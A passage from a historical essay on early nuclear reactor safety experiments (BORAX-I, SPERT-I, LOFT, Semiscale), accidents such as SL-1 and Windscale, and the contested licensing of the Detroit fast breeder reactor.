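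He and Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, set up the Boiling Water Reactor Experiment, or BORAX-I, to find out. Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* describes a core of up to 30 fuel elements, each with 18 thin plates of uranium alloy covered in aluminium. The core sat in an open tank four feet across, half a mile from the trailer where the crew worked the controls. Springs could throw the central control rod down out of the core in less than a quarter of a second. In a typical test, the crew started with the reactor running at about one watt, ejected the rod and let the power climb. A timer inserted the other rods some seconds later, but by then the reactor had usually stopped the surge by itself.

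Argonne calculated that turning 1 per cent of the core's water into steam would cut reactivity by 0.27 per cent. Reactivity is roughly the margin by which each generation of neutrons exceeds the last. The strongest surge of 1953 began with about 2.1 per cent excess reactivity, which would be cancelled by turning 8 per cent of the water into steam. That test threw water thirty feet into the air and bent the fuel plates, but did not melt them. Untermyer's team ran more than two hundred experiments in fourteen months.

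Untermyer also wanted to show that a boiling reactor could be operated beyond its safe limits. Zinn told the AEC that, at worst, the site would be unusable for some weeks. The Safeguards Committee took part in the discussions before the final test. The team chose conditions that it expected would just begin to melt the fuel, extrapolating from only a few earlier runs with cool water.

On 22 July 1954 the crew ejected a control rod worth about 4 per cent in reactivity. The power rose by a factor of *e* every 2.6 milliseconds, fast enough to increase a thousandfold in 18 milliseconds.

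| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released in the fuel | About 80 megawatt-seconds | About 135 megawatt-seconds |
| Fuel that melted | About 4 per cent of the plates | Most of the plates |

The energy was only about 37 kilowatt-hours, a little more than an American home uses in a day, but it heated the fuel in about a hundredth of a second. The explosion broke the tank apart and threw the 2,200-pound control rod mechanism 30 feet into the air. When Zinn shouted to Harold Lichtenberger, the physicist at the controls, to put the rods back in, Lichtenberger replied that one of them was "flying through the air". The explosion also scattered pieces of fuel for 200 to 300 feet.

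Dietrich attributed the low prediction to the uncertainty of extrapolating. The speed of the surge helps explain why so much fuel melted. A fuel plate heats almost evenly in a slower surge, but in one this fast its centre becomes more than twice as hot as its surface before the water boils. Because only the surface makes steam, the inside of the fuel was already very hot when boiling began to shut down the chain reaction. Dietrich could not tell whether steam alone caused the explosion or whether molten aluminium had also reacted chemically with the water.

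The test supported the view of McCullough, Mills and Teller that a runaway would wreck the core without a bomb-like explosion. The damage to the tanks matched what 6 to 17 pounds of TNT would cause. At the trailer, radiation briefly passed 400 milliroentgens an hour and fell below 1 within five minutes. The test was a poor guide to the harm a wrecked power station might do, because BORAX-I had never run at high power for months at a time and so held few long-lived fission products.

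So boiling could protect a reactor against a sizeable surge, but not against every surge. This was enough to make boiling-water reactors commercially attractive. A successor, BORAX-III, supplied electricity to the nearby town of Arco for about an hour in July 1955, and General Electric chose a boiling-water design for Dresden. Commonwealth Edison, Dresden's owner, had lent an employee to the BORAX-I team, so at least one applicant had first-hand knowledge of the experiments.

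### SPERT and an explosion nobody could predict

The AEC wanted students to train on campus reactors like the one in North Carolina, so it hired the Phillips Petroleum Company to find out how much reactivity a student reactor could safely have. Warren Nyer, who helped start the test programme, recalled the worry about "all these graduate students mucking around the reactors". The first Special Power Excursion Reactor Test reactor, SPERT-I, started up in June 1955, and three more followed.

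Phillips spent seven years on milder tests before destroying a core. The BORAX-I tests had gone straight from bending fuel plates to wrecking the reactor, and nobody knew at what point between the two the danger began. *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964) describes how the team approached that point by making each power surge faster than the last. The table shows how long the power took to grow by a factor of *e*, with BORAX-I included for comparison.

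| Test | Milliseconds | Fuel that melted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPERT-I, 1962 | 5.0 | About 0.5 per cent of the plate area | Some plates fused together |
| SPERT-I, 1962 | 4.6 | About 2 per cent of the plate area | Nearly 80 per cent of plates too warped to reuse |
| SPERT-I, 5 November 1962 | 3.2 | 8 per cent of the core completely, 35 per cent partly | Core destroyed |
| BORAX-I, 1954 | 2.6 | Most of the plates | Reactor destroyed |

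For the November test, the team predicted a peak power of 2.3 billion watts and an energy release of 33 megawatt-seconds, and it measured 2.3 billion watts and 31 megawatt-seconds. Steam and the expansion of the hot core stopped the chain reaction as expected, and the power fell to less than 5 per cent of its peak. Then, about 15 milliseconds after the peak, the core exploded. Gauges near it indicated pressures of about 4,000 pounds per square inch, compared with 9 in the previous test.

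The team had prepared for an explosion because of BORAX-I, but had no sign of one in its own measurements. Miller and colleagues thought the plates had warped until they touched, trapping water against molten metal, and that the water had flashed into steam. They also looked for the chemical reaction that Dietrich had been unable to rule out. From the alumina in the debris, they estimated that about 200 grams of aluminium had reacted with water, adding about 4 megawatt-seconds of energy. They concluded that the reaction had made the explosion worse but had probably not started it.

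By 1962, Phillips could predict the chain reaction in a small core to within a few per cent, but it could not predict the effect of the hot fuel on the water around it, and that effect destroyed the reactor. The aluminium plates were also more like the fuel of a campus reactor than the ceramic pellets in a power station.

SPERT-I released only about 0.7 per cent of its fission products to the open air, mainly as noble gases. Monitors found no radioactive iodine, and the AEC's Idaho health staff calculated that less than 0.01 per cent of it could have escaped undetected. The AEC's siting calculation had assumed that a quarter of the core's iodine would enter the containment's air. SPERT-I does not show that this was far too pessimistic, because most of its fuel never melted completely and its core lay under four and a half feet of water, which holds back iodine. A core that melted because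 its water had drained away would not have that protection.

### Why loss of coolant was harder to test

A runaway is over in a fraction of a second and depends mostly on the fuel and the water touching it. Miller and colleagues thought a few plates, perhaps heated without any nuclear reaction, might be enough to study how the SPERT-I explosion began. A loss of coolant lasts much longer and involves the whole plant. High-pressure water rushes out of a broken pipe and turns to steam, the pressure falls, and pumps or tanks inject emergency water while decay heat keeps warming the fuel. The outcome depends on the size and layout of the pipes. For a realistic test, the fuel must also have been running at power beforehand, or it will produce too little decay heat.

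The AEC planned to test all this in one reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT. Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee spoke at the groundbreaking in Idaho on 14 October 1964. According to Idaho National Laboratory, in the planned final test operators would break an 18-inch coolant pipe, delay the control rods and cut off the cooling water. In 1965 Phillips changed the fuel cladding in the design from stainless steel to a zirconium alloy, and had to redo the safety studies.

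The project then lost direction. Some people wanted LOFT to melt a core completely to find out what followed, but Idaho National Laboratory recounts that others objected to the cost. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development for the AEC, imposed strict quality rules like those for submarine reactors. Work stopped and started, and the AEC withheld money that Congress had already approved. The reactor was also difficult to build because it had to survive losing its water repeatedly. Its designers reworked the water system and added a tank to catch what came out, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Endowment of Uranium*.

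### The Semiscale results of 1970–71

While LOFT was delayed, engineers at the Idaho station experimented with Semiscale, a small reactor model with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. They broke a pipe, measured how the water escaped, and used the results to write computer programs, known as codes, that predicted how emergency cooling would perform.

In Semiscale tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure in the coolant pipes unexpectedly kept the emergency water from reaching the core after certain breaks, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*. This was alarming because the safety of the large plants then being built depended on emergency cooling, since their containments might not hold a melted core. Idaho National Laboratory's *Semiscale Blowdown Tests* notes that assumed safety margins "were revised downward", and the results added to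 the pressure on the AEC to write specific rules for emergency cooling.

The Semiscale tests did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. The laboratory's *Semiscale blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) project test report*, which covered one of the tests with emergency water, warned of "substantial and significant differences" between the apparatus and a large reactor, and offered the data as a way to assess the computer codes. Steam that blocked the water in a small model might or might not escape by another route in a large plant. But the codes had not predicted the blockage, and the same kind of code was the main evidence that the large plants were safe.

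### LOFT runs at last

Engineers finished six LOFT tests without nuclear heat in April 1978. They ran the first test with nuclear heat that December, fourteen years after construction began. This test simulated a complete break of a large pipe, with water pouring from both ends. Time magazine reported that critics complained nobody had properly tested a core cooling system in 27 years of atomic power.

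*LOFT Results Demonstrate Resistance of Unpressurized PWR Fuel to Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (1980) reported that the fuel appeared fit to use again after three early large-break tests, two of them with nuclear heat. The test rods were unpressurized, whereas many commercial plants used rods filled with pressurized gas, which can make hot cladding swell and burst.

LOFT was also small. Reeder and Berta's *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility* gives its power as 50 thermal megawatts, a sixtieth of a large plant's 3,000, and describes it as scaled by volume. Scaling by volume can change how much metal the water touches. If a pipe keeps its length but shrinks to a sixtieth of its volume, its diameter falls by a factor of about eight (√60), and each litre of water touches about eight times as much metal. Hot pipe walls then boil a larger share of the water than they would in the full-size plant.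 A code can allow for this, but engineers had no full-size accident to check the allowance against.

None of these experiments was designed to study how operators behave under stress. The crews had arranged the failures, so they knew which one was coming. In 1955, a human error melted part of the core of EBR-I, an experimental breeder reactor, during a test that was not meant to study such errors.

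The accident at Three Mile Island came less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test. LOFT's managers designed a series of tests to imitate the accident by December 1980. LOFT could reproduce a long chain of small failures, but until such an accident happened, the experimenters had to think of it themselves, as with analysis on paper. Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* counts 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985, in the last of which experimenters deliberately melted a bundle of fuel.

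### How far the licensers relied on the tests

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the SPERT analysts sent their reports and recommendations on runaways to the AEC and the Safeguards Committee, and physicists working for utilities studied them when choosing a type of reactor. Reactor designers also used SPERT-I directly. *The WAPD-SPERT-1 Experiment* describes how they replaced one of its 28 fuel assemblies with uranium-zirconium plates to see how well such fuel would shut itself down. This is good evidence that the results reached decision-makers, but weaker evidence that any particular licence depended on them, and it comes mostly from the laboratory that did the work.

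Reviewers could compare an applicant's calculations for a runaway with measurements from small real cores, but for a broken pipe they had to rely on codes that nobody had checked in a nuclear reactor until LOFT did so in December 1978. By then many large plants were already running, and LOFT was testing assumptions the AEC had used to license them years before.

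## Accidents at test, military and foreign reactors

While engineers in Idaho were deliberately wrecking reactors, six accidents at other reactors damaged fuel in Canada, England and the United States. They happened between 1952 and 1961, and the last one killed three men. None of the six reactors was a commercial power plant, and only one held an AEC licence, but the accidents were the closest thing the licensers had to a record of disasters.

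### Four accidents with positive feedback

The BORAX-I tests had shown that boiling weakens the chain reaction in a reactor whose cooling water also slows its neutrons. In some other designs, a rise in heat or power causes a further rise. *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Thompson and Beckerley, 1964), a handbook prepared for the AEC, lists this positive feedback as an important factor in the accidents at NRX, EBR-I, Windscale and the Sodium Reactor Experiment.

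NRX was a research reactor at Chalk River in Ontario. Heavy water slowed its neutrons, while ordinary water cooled the fuel and absorbed some of the neutrons. On 12 December 1952 an operator opened the wrong valves, which let several shutdown rods rise out of the core. When the crew tried to put them back, some did not drop all the way. Cooling water boiled away, and with less water to absorb neutrons, the power rose further and some of the fuel melted. Radioactive water flooded the basement, but no one was seriously injured. Canadian engineers later said the accident taught them to keep shutdown equipment separate from the ordinary controls. The United States had no reactor licensing law at the time.

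At EBR-I, the experimental breeder in Idaho, Argonne's scientists knew that the core could gain reactivity as it warmed up. On 29 November 1955 they were studying this effect by slowly raising the power while cutting the flow of coolant. They knew the fuel might melt and had planned a quick shutdown, but the operator misunderstood the order and lowered the control rods with a slow motor. The chief scientist then triggered the fast scram himself. The episode took two seconds and melted part of the core, but injured nobody. According to Mazuzan and Walker, later analysis traced the surge to fuel rods that had bowed in the heat. Six months later the Safeguards Committee cited the accident when it raised doubts about the Detroit breeder in a licensing review.

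The AEC's Sodium Reactor Experiment, near Los Angeles, used liquid sodium as its coolant. In July 1959, residue from an oily fluid that had leaked from a pump seal blocked some of the coolant channels. The power surged on 13 July, but the operators kept running the reactor on and off for nearly two more weeks before they found that 13 of its 43 fuel elements were damaged. Radioactive gas escaped from the plant, and people still dispute how much other radioactive material did. The reactor had no licence because the AEC did not license its own reactors.

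Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two air-cooled reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. The reactors used graphite to slow neutrons. The neutrons knocked atoms in the graphite out of place, which stored energy in it. Operators had to release this energy from time to time by warming the reactor, and the release heated the graphite further. One of the reactors caught fire during such an operation in October 1957. An official inquiry under the physicist William Penney blamed a second round of heating, which the operators had applied too soon, and instruments poorly suited to the job.

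About 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, more than a thousand times as much as at Three Mile Island. Officials worried most about young children drinking contaminated milk. They banned milk from 17 farms, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority paid farmers £60,000 for the milk they had to throw away. Thompson and Beckerley thought this accident came closer to seriously affecting public health than any other reactor accident before 1964.

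Nuclear Engineering International also credits the Windscale fire with drawing much more attention to dose limits for particular radioactive substances. The AEC's 1962 siting rule did include a separate limit for iodine. But Brookhaven had named iodine as one of the most dangerous fission products seven months before the fire, so American reviewers did not need the fire to learn of the danger.

### A licensed reactor near Pittsburgh

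The Westinghouse Testing Reactor, about 20 miles south-east of Pittsburgh, was the only one of the six with an AEC licence. Westinghouse used it to test reactor materials and parts. Tardiff (1962), in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents*, describes how the company was raising the reactor's power from the originally licensed 20 thermal megawatts to the 60 it was designed for. As part of this work, staff wanted to see how the reactor behaved when the water just began to boil.

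On the evening of 3 April 1960 the operators reset the safety circuits to allow a lower flow of coolant and cut the flow from 15,000 gallons a minute to 5,250. At 8.35 p.m. the power began to fall from about 38 megawatts, and within two minutes it had reached 17. A fuel element had melted and blocked its own coolant channels, and steam in the channels had weakened the chain reaction. The operators saw no reason for the drop and did not recognise it as a warning. An automatic control pulled one control rod out to its limit, and the operators pulled out the others by hand until the power was back at 38 megawatts, which made the damage worse. Radiation alarms began at 8.40, and the operators scrammed the reactor four minutes later.

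Fission products spread through the whole cooling system and the staff had to evacuate, but nobody received more than the permitted dose. The AEC's licensing division blamed too little coolant, a poorly bonded fuel element, or both. Westinghouse could not determine which, but it found dozens of defects when it inspected about 100 unused elements from the same batch. Tardiff argued that stricter inspection would cost very little compared with cleaning up after an accident. He did not mention any change to the company's licence or to the AEC's rules.

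Operators had made a similar mistake before. Thompson and Beckerley list two earlier accidents, at Hanford in 1954 and in Idaho in 1958, in which control rods came out after the instruments indicated a fall in power. Their list was published four years after the Westinghouse accident, so the crew there could not have used it.

### How one rod destroyed SL-1

SL-1 was a small power plant in Idaho that the AEC built for the Army, which wanted reactors for remote bases in the Arctic. It produced 3 megawatts of heat. The core had room for 59 fuel elements and nine control rods, but early tests showed that 40 elements and five rods would be enough. The designers chose the smaller core because a light, compact plant would be cheaper to transport. As a result, an unusually large share of the control of the reactor depended on the central rod.

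A core is shut down when its rods cancel more reactivity than the fuel supplies. Suppose the fuel supplies 6 per cent, four outer rods cancel 1 per cent each, and a central rod cancels 5. The core is 3 per cent below criticality with all the rods in, but 2 per cent above it with only the central rod out. Nine rods that cancel 1 per cent each would also hold the core 3 per cent below criticality, and it would stay 2 per cent below with any one of them out. SL-1's real figures were different, but like the five-rod core in this example, it could go above criticality with only its central rod out.

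SL-1 became more dangerous as its core aged. Early in the core's life, the reactor became critical when the central rod was 19.2 inches out and the others were fully in. By September 1960 it took only 14.3 inches. The designers had expected reactivity to rise somewhat at first, but it rose faster than they had calculated. Strips of boron, which absorbed neutrons, had corroded and bowed, and pieces had come off. In November the operators added strips of cadmium, another absorber, which Tardiff says restored about 1 per cent of reactivity margin, but nobody measured the central rod's critical position again.

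On the evening of 3 January 1961, three servicemen were reconnecting the rods to their motors after maintenance, which meant lifting each rod by hand. Their instructions limited the lift to 4 inches, but nothing in the mechanism stopped them from pulling a rod completely out. At 9.01 p.m. the central rod rose to about 20 inches.

In a reactor just past criticality, the power grows slowly enough to control because the chain reaction still depends on the small share of neutrons that fission products release late, about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235. Once the excess reactivity exceeds that share, a condition called prompt criticality, the neutrons released at the moment of fission can keep the reaction growing by themselves, and the power can multiply many times in a few thousandths of a second.

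SL-1 went past that point. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the heat turned the water around the fuel to steam within four milliseconds. The steam drove the water above it into the vessel's lid, at a pressure that may have reached 10,000 pounds per square inch. The impact threw the vessel upwards, broke its pipes and shot metal plugs out of the top. Two of the men died at once and the third soon afterwards.

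When the core was new, lifting the rod to 20 inches would have taken it less than an inch past the critical position. By January 1961 the critical position had probably dropped to between 14 and 16 inches, so the same lift took the rod 4 to 6 inches past it.

Radiation above the reactor measured 500 to 1,000 roentgens an hour. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) reports that 22 of the people who responded to the alarm received between 3 and 27 roentgens. Little radioactive material escaped outdoors, although the building was made of thin steel plate with ordinary doors. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, said an accident like this near a city would have overexposed thousands of people. Some people replied that the radioactivity had mostly stayed inside even without a proper containment.

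That reply was weak, because SL-1 had less than one two-hundredth of Dresden's power. It had also been shut down for eleven days, long enough for about 60 per cent of its iodine-131 to decay.

### What the investigators found

An AEC board of inquiry concluded that movement of the central rod was the most likely cause but could not explain why the rod had moved. General Electric, which took the wreckage apart, reported in July 1962 that only lifting the rod by hand fitted the evidence. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* describes how investigators asked men of different strengths to lift a rod of the same weight in a mock-up. Nobody knows whether one of the crew pulled the reactor's rod out deliberately or was pulling hard because it was stuck when it suddenly came free.

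A rod could plausibly have stuck. In the operating logs, Tardiff counted 84 unsatisfactory rod movements out of 4,300, and 33 instances of sluggish or sticking rods in November and December 1960 alone. Combustion Engineering, the contractor that ran SL-1, had not reported the increase in these problems to the AEC. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the board found that the core and its controls were in such poor condition that a prudent operator would have shut the reactor down. The board also blamed the AEC for never making clear which of its offices was responsible for continuing safety checks.

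SL-1 did not need a licence, but the AEC's licensing staff and the Safeguards Committee had both reviewed it before it started up in 1958. They may not have reviewed the final core design, because the designers settled on five control rods only during the first low-power tests. The core's boron strips fell apart two years later, so the reviewers could not have found that damage either. After start-up, most of the formal inspections dealt with radiation protection and ordinary industrial safety, and the inspection teams included no reactor engineers.

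Thompson and Beckerley count SL-1 as the third recorded accident in which someone lifted a control rod by hand, and complain that "no one has bothered to set down the lesson". In one of the earlier accidents, in 1952, someone at Argonne, which was later the prime contractor for SL-1, pulled out the central control rod of a small experimental assembly by hand and exposed four people to radiation.

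### What the AEC changed after SL-1

The clearest effect on licensing was immediate. The AEC surveyed all 47 licensed reactors in the country about their shutdown procedures and control equipment, then modified some licences to limit how the owners could run their reactors. It also told the managers of its own reactors to check their shutdown margins and to allow operation and maintenance only under fully qualified supervisors.

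In June 1961 Commissioner Robert Wilson told the Joint Committee that future designs would not let a reactor go critical when a single rod moved. This was a statement of policy, and the AEC did not issue general written design criteria until ten years later. Designers have since had to show that a reactor stays shut down even with its most effective rod fully out of the core. The same margin protects against a rod that sticks outside the core when the others scram.

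The AEC ordered detailed written procedures for its low-power experimental reactors. Joe Hensheid, who supervised one of them in Idaho, called the accident "a big watershed point". He remembered two-page procedures growing into thick books, and some reactors staying shut for two years while committees reviewed them. His recollection is consistent with the AEC's orders.

General Electric and Westinghouse feared that the SL-1 accident would turn the public against reactors for years, but Idaho National Laboratory found no immediate change in public opinion. The Army continued its small power plant programme after the accident and cancelled it in 1965 because of the plants' high initial cost and the expense of the Vietnam War. SL-1 became a standard example in books against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, but this later use is weak evidence about licensing in 1961.

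### Britain's licensing law came after Windscale

Britain is a good comparison because it started from a similar position. It built its bomb programme in secret under state ownership, and Parliament passed an Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the same year as Congress. But Britain did not require reactor licences until after its worst accident.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy law giving the state control | 1946 | 1946 |
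| First large power station on the grid | 1957, Shippingport | 1956, Calder Hall |
| Law requiring reactor licences | 1954 | 1959 |
| Reactors exempt from licences | The AEC's own | The Atomic Energy Authority's own |

The government announced its plan for licensing and inspection on 10 February 1958, four months after the fire, according to Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, who presented the bill that November (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1958). Reginald Maudling told the Commons that the bill had two purposes, safety and compensation for anyone harmed by an accident (Hansard, 1959). Congress had dealt with these in two separate laws. The Commons held its final debate on the bill in July 1959, and the government then set up a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate.

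Later accounts disagree about how much the Windscale fire contributed to the Act and the inspectorate. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* says the fire led to both, and *1960s*, from the archive of Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, also gives it as the reason for regulation. But Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years* says that officials had already proposed an independent inspectorate and that the fire only hastened it.

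This more modest claim is easier to believe. Electricity boards were already building nuclear stations in 1957, and somebody outside the Atomic Energy Authority would have to check them. The new law also exempted the Authority, which owned the reactor that burned at Windscale. Parliament is unlikely to have done that if its main aim was to prevent another such fire.

In December 1958, one member of the House of Lords cited the fire as a reason to wait, arguing that the time had "certainly not come for wide-scale licensing of private enterprise" (Hansard, 1958).

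Secrecy and state ownership were therefore not enough to produce a licensing system. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain required licences when someone other than the atomic agency was going to own reactors. The United States did this before any private power reactor existed, and Britain did it while its electricity boards were building theirs. Two countries are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the change of ownership mattered more than the earlier state monopoly.

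### Did small accidents replace a disaster?

Disasters in other industries have often forced governments to regulate. The reactor accidents can be read as having done the same, with far fewer deaths. SL-1 is the best evidence for this reading, because the AEC changed licences and set a policy on control rods within months of the accident. The Safeguards Committee's use of the EBR-I accident also supports it.

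Safety review in the United States began before any of the six accidents, and only the NRX accident came before the 1954 Act. The evidence therefore better supports the view that the accidents refined an existing system. Some of the refinements are also hard to document. For example, the Westinghouse accident happened at a licensed reactor, but its main recorded lesson was to inspect fuel more carefully.

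These small accidents also gave warnings that regulators were slow to apply to power plants. An operator at EBR-I misunderstood an order, the crew at Westinghouse misread a fall in power, and the contractor at SL-1 did not report that rods were sticking more often. All of this was on record by 1962. But according to the NRC's *Our History*, it was after the larger accident at Three Mile Island that the agency put much greater emphasis on operator training, how people and machines work together, small equipment failures and the operating history of plants.

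Accidents at test, military and foreign reactors could not have fully replaced experience of a major power plant accident, because none of them seriously harmed the public. They gave American regulators no experience of evacuating a city, paying thousands of claims or relying on a power plant's containment after a meltdown.

Lessons from the small accidents came closest to substituting for those of a disaster in emergency planning. Radiation at SL-1 exceeded the range of the rescuers' instruments, and manufacturers afterwards raised the upper limit to 1,000 roentgens an hour. Other AEC laboratories and commercial plants trained their staff with a film about the response. C. Wayne Bills, who helped manage the recovery, said he received about one call a month about SL-1 for more than twenty years. After the accident at Three Mile Island, recovery planners there studied his team's methods for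 decontamination, photography and measuring radiation.

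## The Detroit breeder reactor, a permit granted despite expert doubts

When EBR-I melted down in November 1955, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison was about to apply for permission to build a far larger breeder reactor, so reviewers would want to know whether it could fail in the same way. The group's licence became the first reactor licence that anyone contested. The case also tested the assumption behind conditional permits, that safety questions could stay open until the plant was finished.

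### The plan for Lagoona Beach

Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, formed one consortium to design the reactor and another, the Power Reactor Development Company, to build, own and run it. The plant would produce 100 megawatts of electricity. Its site was 900 acres at Lagoona Beach, on the western shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles south of Detroit and 30 miles north of Toledo. Monroe, a city of 20,000, was seven miles away.

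A breeder makes more fuel than it uses. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports* (1961), which contain the final ruling in the case, put the expected ratio at about 1.2 to 1. An ordinary reactor slows its neutrons to about a mile a second. The Detroit design had nothing to slow them, so neutrons traveling at thousands of miles a second would cause most of the fissions. Spare neutrons would escape into a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 and turn some of it into plutonium.

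Water would have slowed the neutrons, so the designers chose liquid sodium as the coolant. Sodium carries heat very well and boils at such a high temperature that the system could run at low pressure. But it can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The designers put a second loop of sodium between the radioactive sodium and the steam generators, so that a leak in the generators would not start a radioactive fire.

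The use of fast neutrons raised harder questions. Reviewers wanted proof that a rise in temperature would weaken the chain reaction, because a rise had sometimes strengthened it at EBR-I. They also worried about melted fuel. Losing the water in a water-cooled reactor tends to stop the chain reaction, but a fast reactor has no such protection, so melted fuel that collected at the bottom of the vessel could start a new chain reaction. More of the core might then fall on top of it.

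In March 1956 Wayne Jens, a physicist working for the company, presented three hypothetical accidents to the reviewers. In one, the sodium boiled away and the blanket squeezed the core together, releasing as much energy as five tons of TNT. He had not yet calculated how much energy melted fuel would release if it fell together. The company later described a containment that could withstand an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only part of the energy in such an accident would act as a blast, but in early 1956 nobody could say how large that part was.

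### What the Safeguards Committee advised

The company began meeting the Safeguards Committee ten months before it applied for a permit. In the spring of 1955, a three-man subcommittee under Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, was willing to accept the site without first requiring a prototype somewhere remote. That June, the full committee liked the site's weather, water and geology, but warned that nobody had tested the company's safety assumptions by experiment. It wanted those tests before it would consider recommending that such a reactor run so close to a populated area.

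The company applied on 7 January 1956. The committee met its representatives in Chicago on 3 June and sent its advice to the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, three days later. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. They doubted that the AEC's existing research would supply the information before the planned start in 1959 or 1960. They thought it "impossible to say" whether even a larger programme would do so in time.

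They asked for a clear demonstration that the instability seen at EBR-I could not occur in the new design, and for experiments on how a melting core would move and whether the containment would hold. They also wanted the AEC to speed up EBR-II, a 15-megawatt (electric) breeder planned for Idaho, and if necessary turn it into a true prototype of the Detroit reactor.

The committee was unanimous about this advice, but its members disagreed about how likely the experiments were to give the assurance it wanted. Brooks told AEC officials that he was about 95 per cent confident they would, while some members' confidence was as low as 50 per cent. Yet even he saw the lack of a prototype as a serious argument against a licence. He wrote that new technology always produced surprises, and that many were matters of "apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. A prototype could reveal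 problems that no one had thought to test for in experiments.

### How the AEC handled the letter

The AEC treated the letter as a private document. It had not yet decided whether to grant the permit when its chairman, Lewis Strauss, appeared before a House appropriations subcommittee on 28 June and defended the slow progress of private reactors. To show that the Detroit company was serious, he said it would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there.

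The next day, Commissioner Thomas Murray told the same subcommittee about the letter and read out its conclusions. He was partly arguing for money, since the subcommittee had cut a $55 million research request to $15 million. But he also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee. Anderson recalled that Murray expected the AEC to ignore the warning.

Anderson demanded a copy of the letter. The AEC sent one on 13 July and asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", but the Joint Committee rejected that condition and returned it. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for the letter, and Fields refused. AEC officials argued that advisers would be less candid if outsiders could read their advice before a decision. This was a reasonable concern, but Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, had already given the company a copy in mid-June, so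 it could answer criticisms that the state was not allowed to read. In October the AEC published the letter and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

### The vote on the permit

On 11 July the company amended its application, promising many of the tests the committee wanted. Price's staff then recommended a permit. They agreed with the committee that nobody could yet give assurance of safe operation, and they called the step up from EBR-I "of unprecedented magnitude". But they thought the problems could be solved in time and that the containment would hold the maximum credible accident. Price told the commissioners that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them.

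The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) gives the date as 2 August. Before voting, Murray asked the Safeguards Committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, whether his views had changed since June. McCullough said they had not, and Murray voted no. Commissioner Harold Vance voted yes but admitted that the AEC was doing something it "ordinarily would not do". He thought the chances of solving the problems were very good, and that waiting for proof might delay an important programme. Murray asked the others to mention the split vote in the press release, but they declined.

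The AEC issued the permit on 4 August. To get an operating licence later, the company had to submit a final hazards summary report showing reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public.

Critics accused the AEC of overruling its own experts, but a week after the vote McCullough told his committee that the AEC had not gone against its advice, because it had tied the project to further research on fast reactors. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution". The committee had described what it did not know but had not told the AEC to refuse the permit. Brooks thought the committee's job was to take the most cautious view of the hazard and let the commissioners decide how much risk to accept. The commissioners accepted the risk of an expensive failure and promised to decide later about the risk to the public.

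### Whether the AEC could still say no

Anderson called the AEC's methods "star chamber" proceedings, after the secretive English court, and Representative Chet Holifield called them "reckless and arrogant". On 31 August three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to hold a hearing and to suspend the permit in the meantime. Anderson had suggested this to Walter Reuther, the head of the automobile workers' union.

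The unions had political reasons for opposing the permit as well as fears about safety. They wanted the government to build reactors itself, and Congress had just rejected a bill that would have had it do so. One of Reuther's staff advised him that the time was "ripe to expose" the permit as proof that Strauss would relax safety to help private enterprise. In public, Reuther said the unions would support the reactor if it proved safe. Michigan's study committee had already judged the permit's conditions adequate, and the governor accepted its view.

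The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, argued that once a company had spent a fortune on a reactor, the pressure to let it run would be irresistible, so the AEC had to be satisfied that the reactor was safe before construction began. The commissioners replied that the company had known since "before the first shovel of dirt was moved" that it might never get an operating licence. They said it was taking a financial risk "with its eyes wide open", and called the idea that this could put pressure on the AEC "quite absurd".

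The company had spent about $8 million by June 1956 and expected the whole project to cost about $43 million, so refusing an operating licence at the end would waste about five times as much money as refusing the permit.

The AEC granted the hearing but let construction continue, with Murray again dissenting. The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and produced nearly 4,000 pages of transcript. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist and a consultant to the company, testified that engineers could disturb the reactor slightly at 50 to 100 thermal megawatts and predict from its response any instability at 300 megawatts. Manson Benedict of the Safeguards Committee agreed such tests could work, but he wanted them to wait until researchers had identified the cause of the trouble at EBR-I and shown the method was valid for fast reactors. Sigal then asked four other committee members whether they still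 agreed with their 1956 letter. All four did, though they said research had progressed since then.

No atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions. In December 1956 Price had told AEC employees not to testify voluntarily except on the agency's behalf, and had warned its consultants that testifying might break conflict-of-interest laws. Fields narrowed the warning in late January, after the hearing had begun. The commissioners later described the range of expert testimony as "surprisingly narrow", though their own staff had helped to limit it.

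In the middle of the hearing, the AEC announced a contract giving the company up to $4.45 million of research and training, and free use of its fuel for up to five years. The terms were standard, and the AEC insisted that they did not decide whether the company would get the licence. But Sigal could point out that the agency judging the reactor had agreed to help pay for it. The Joint Committee refused to authorise the money and voted $1.5 million for general research on fast breeders in the AEC's own laboratories.

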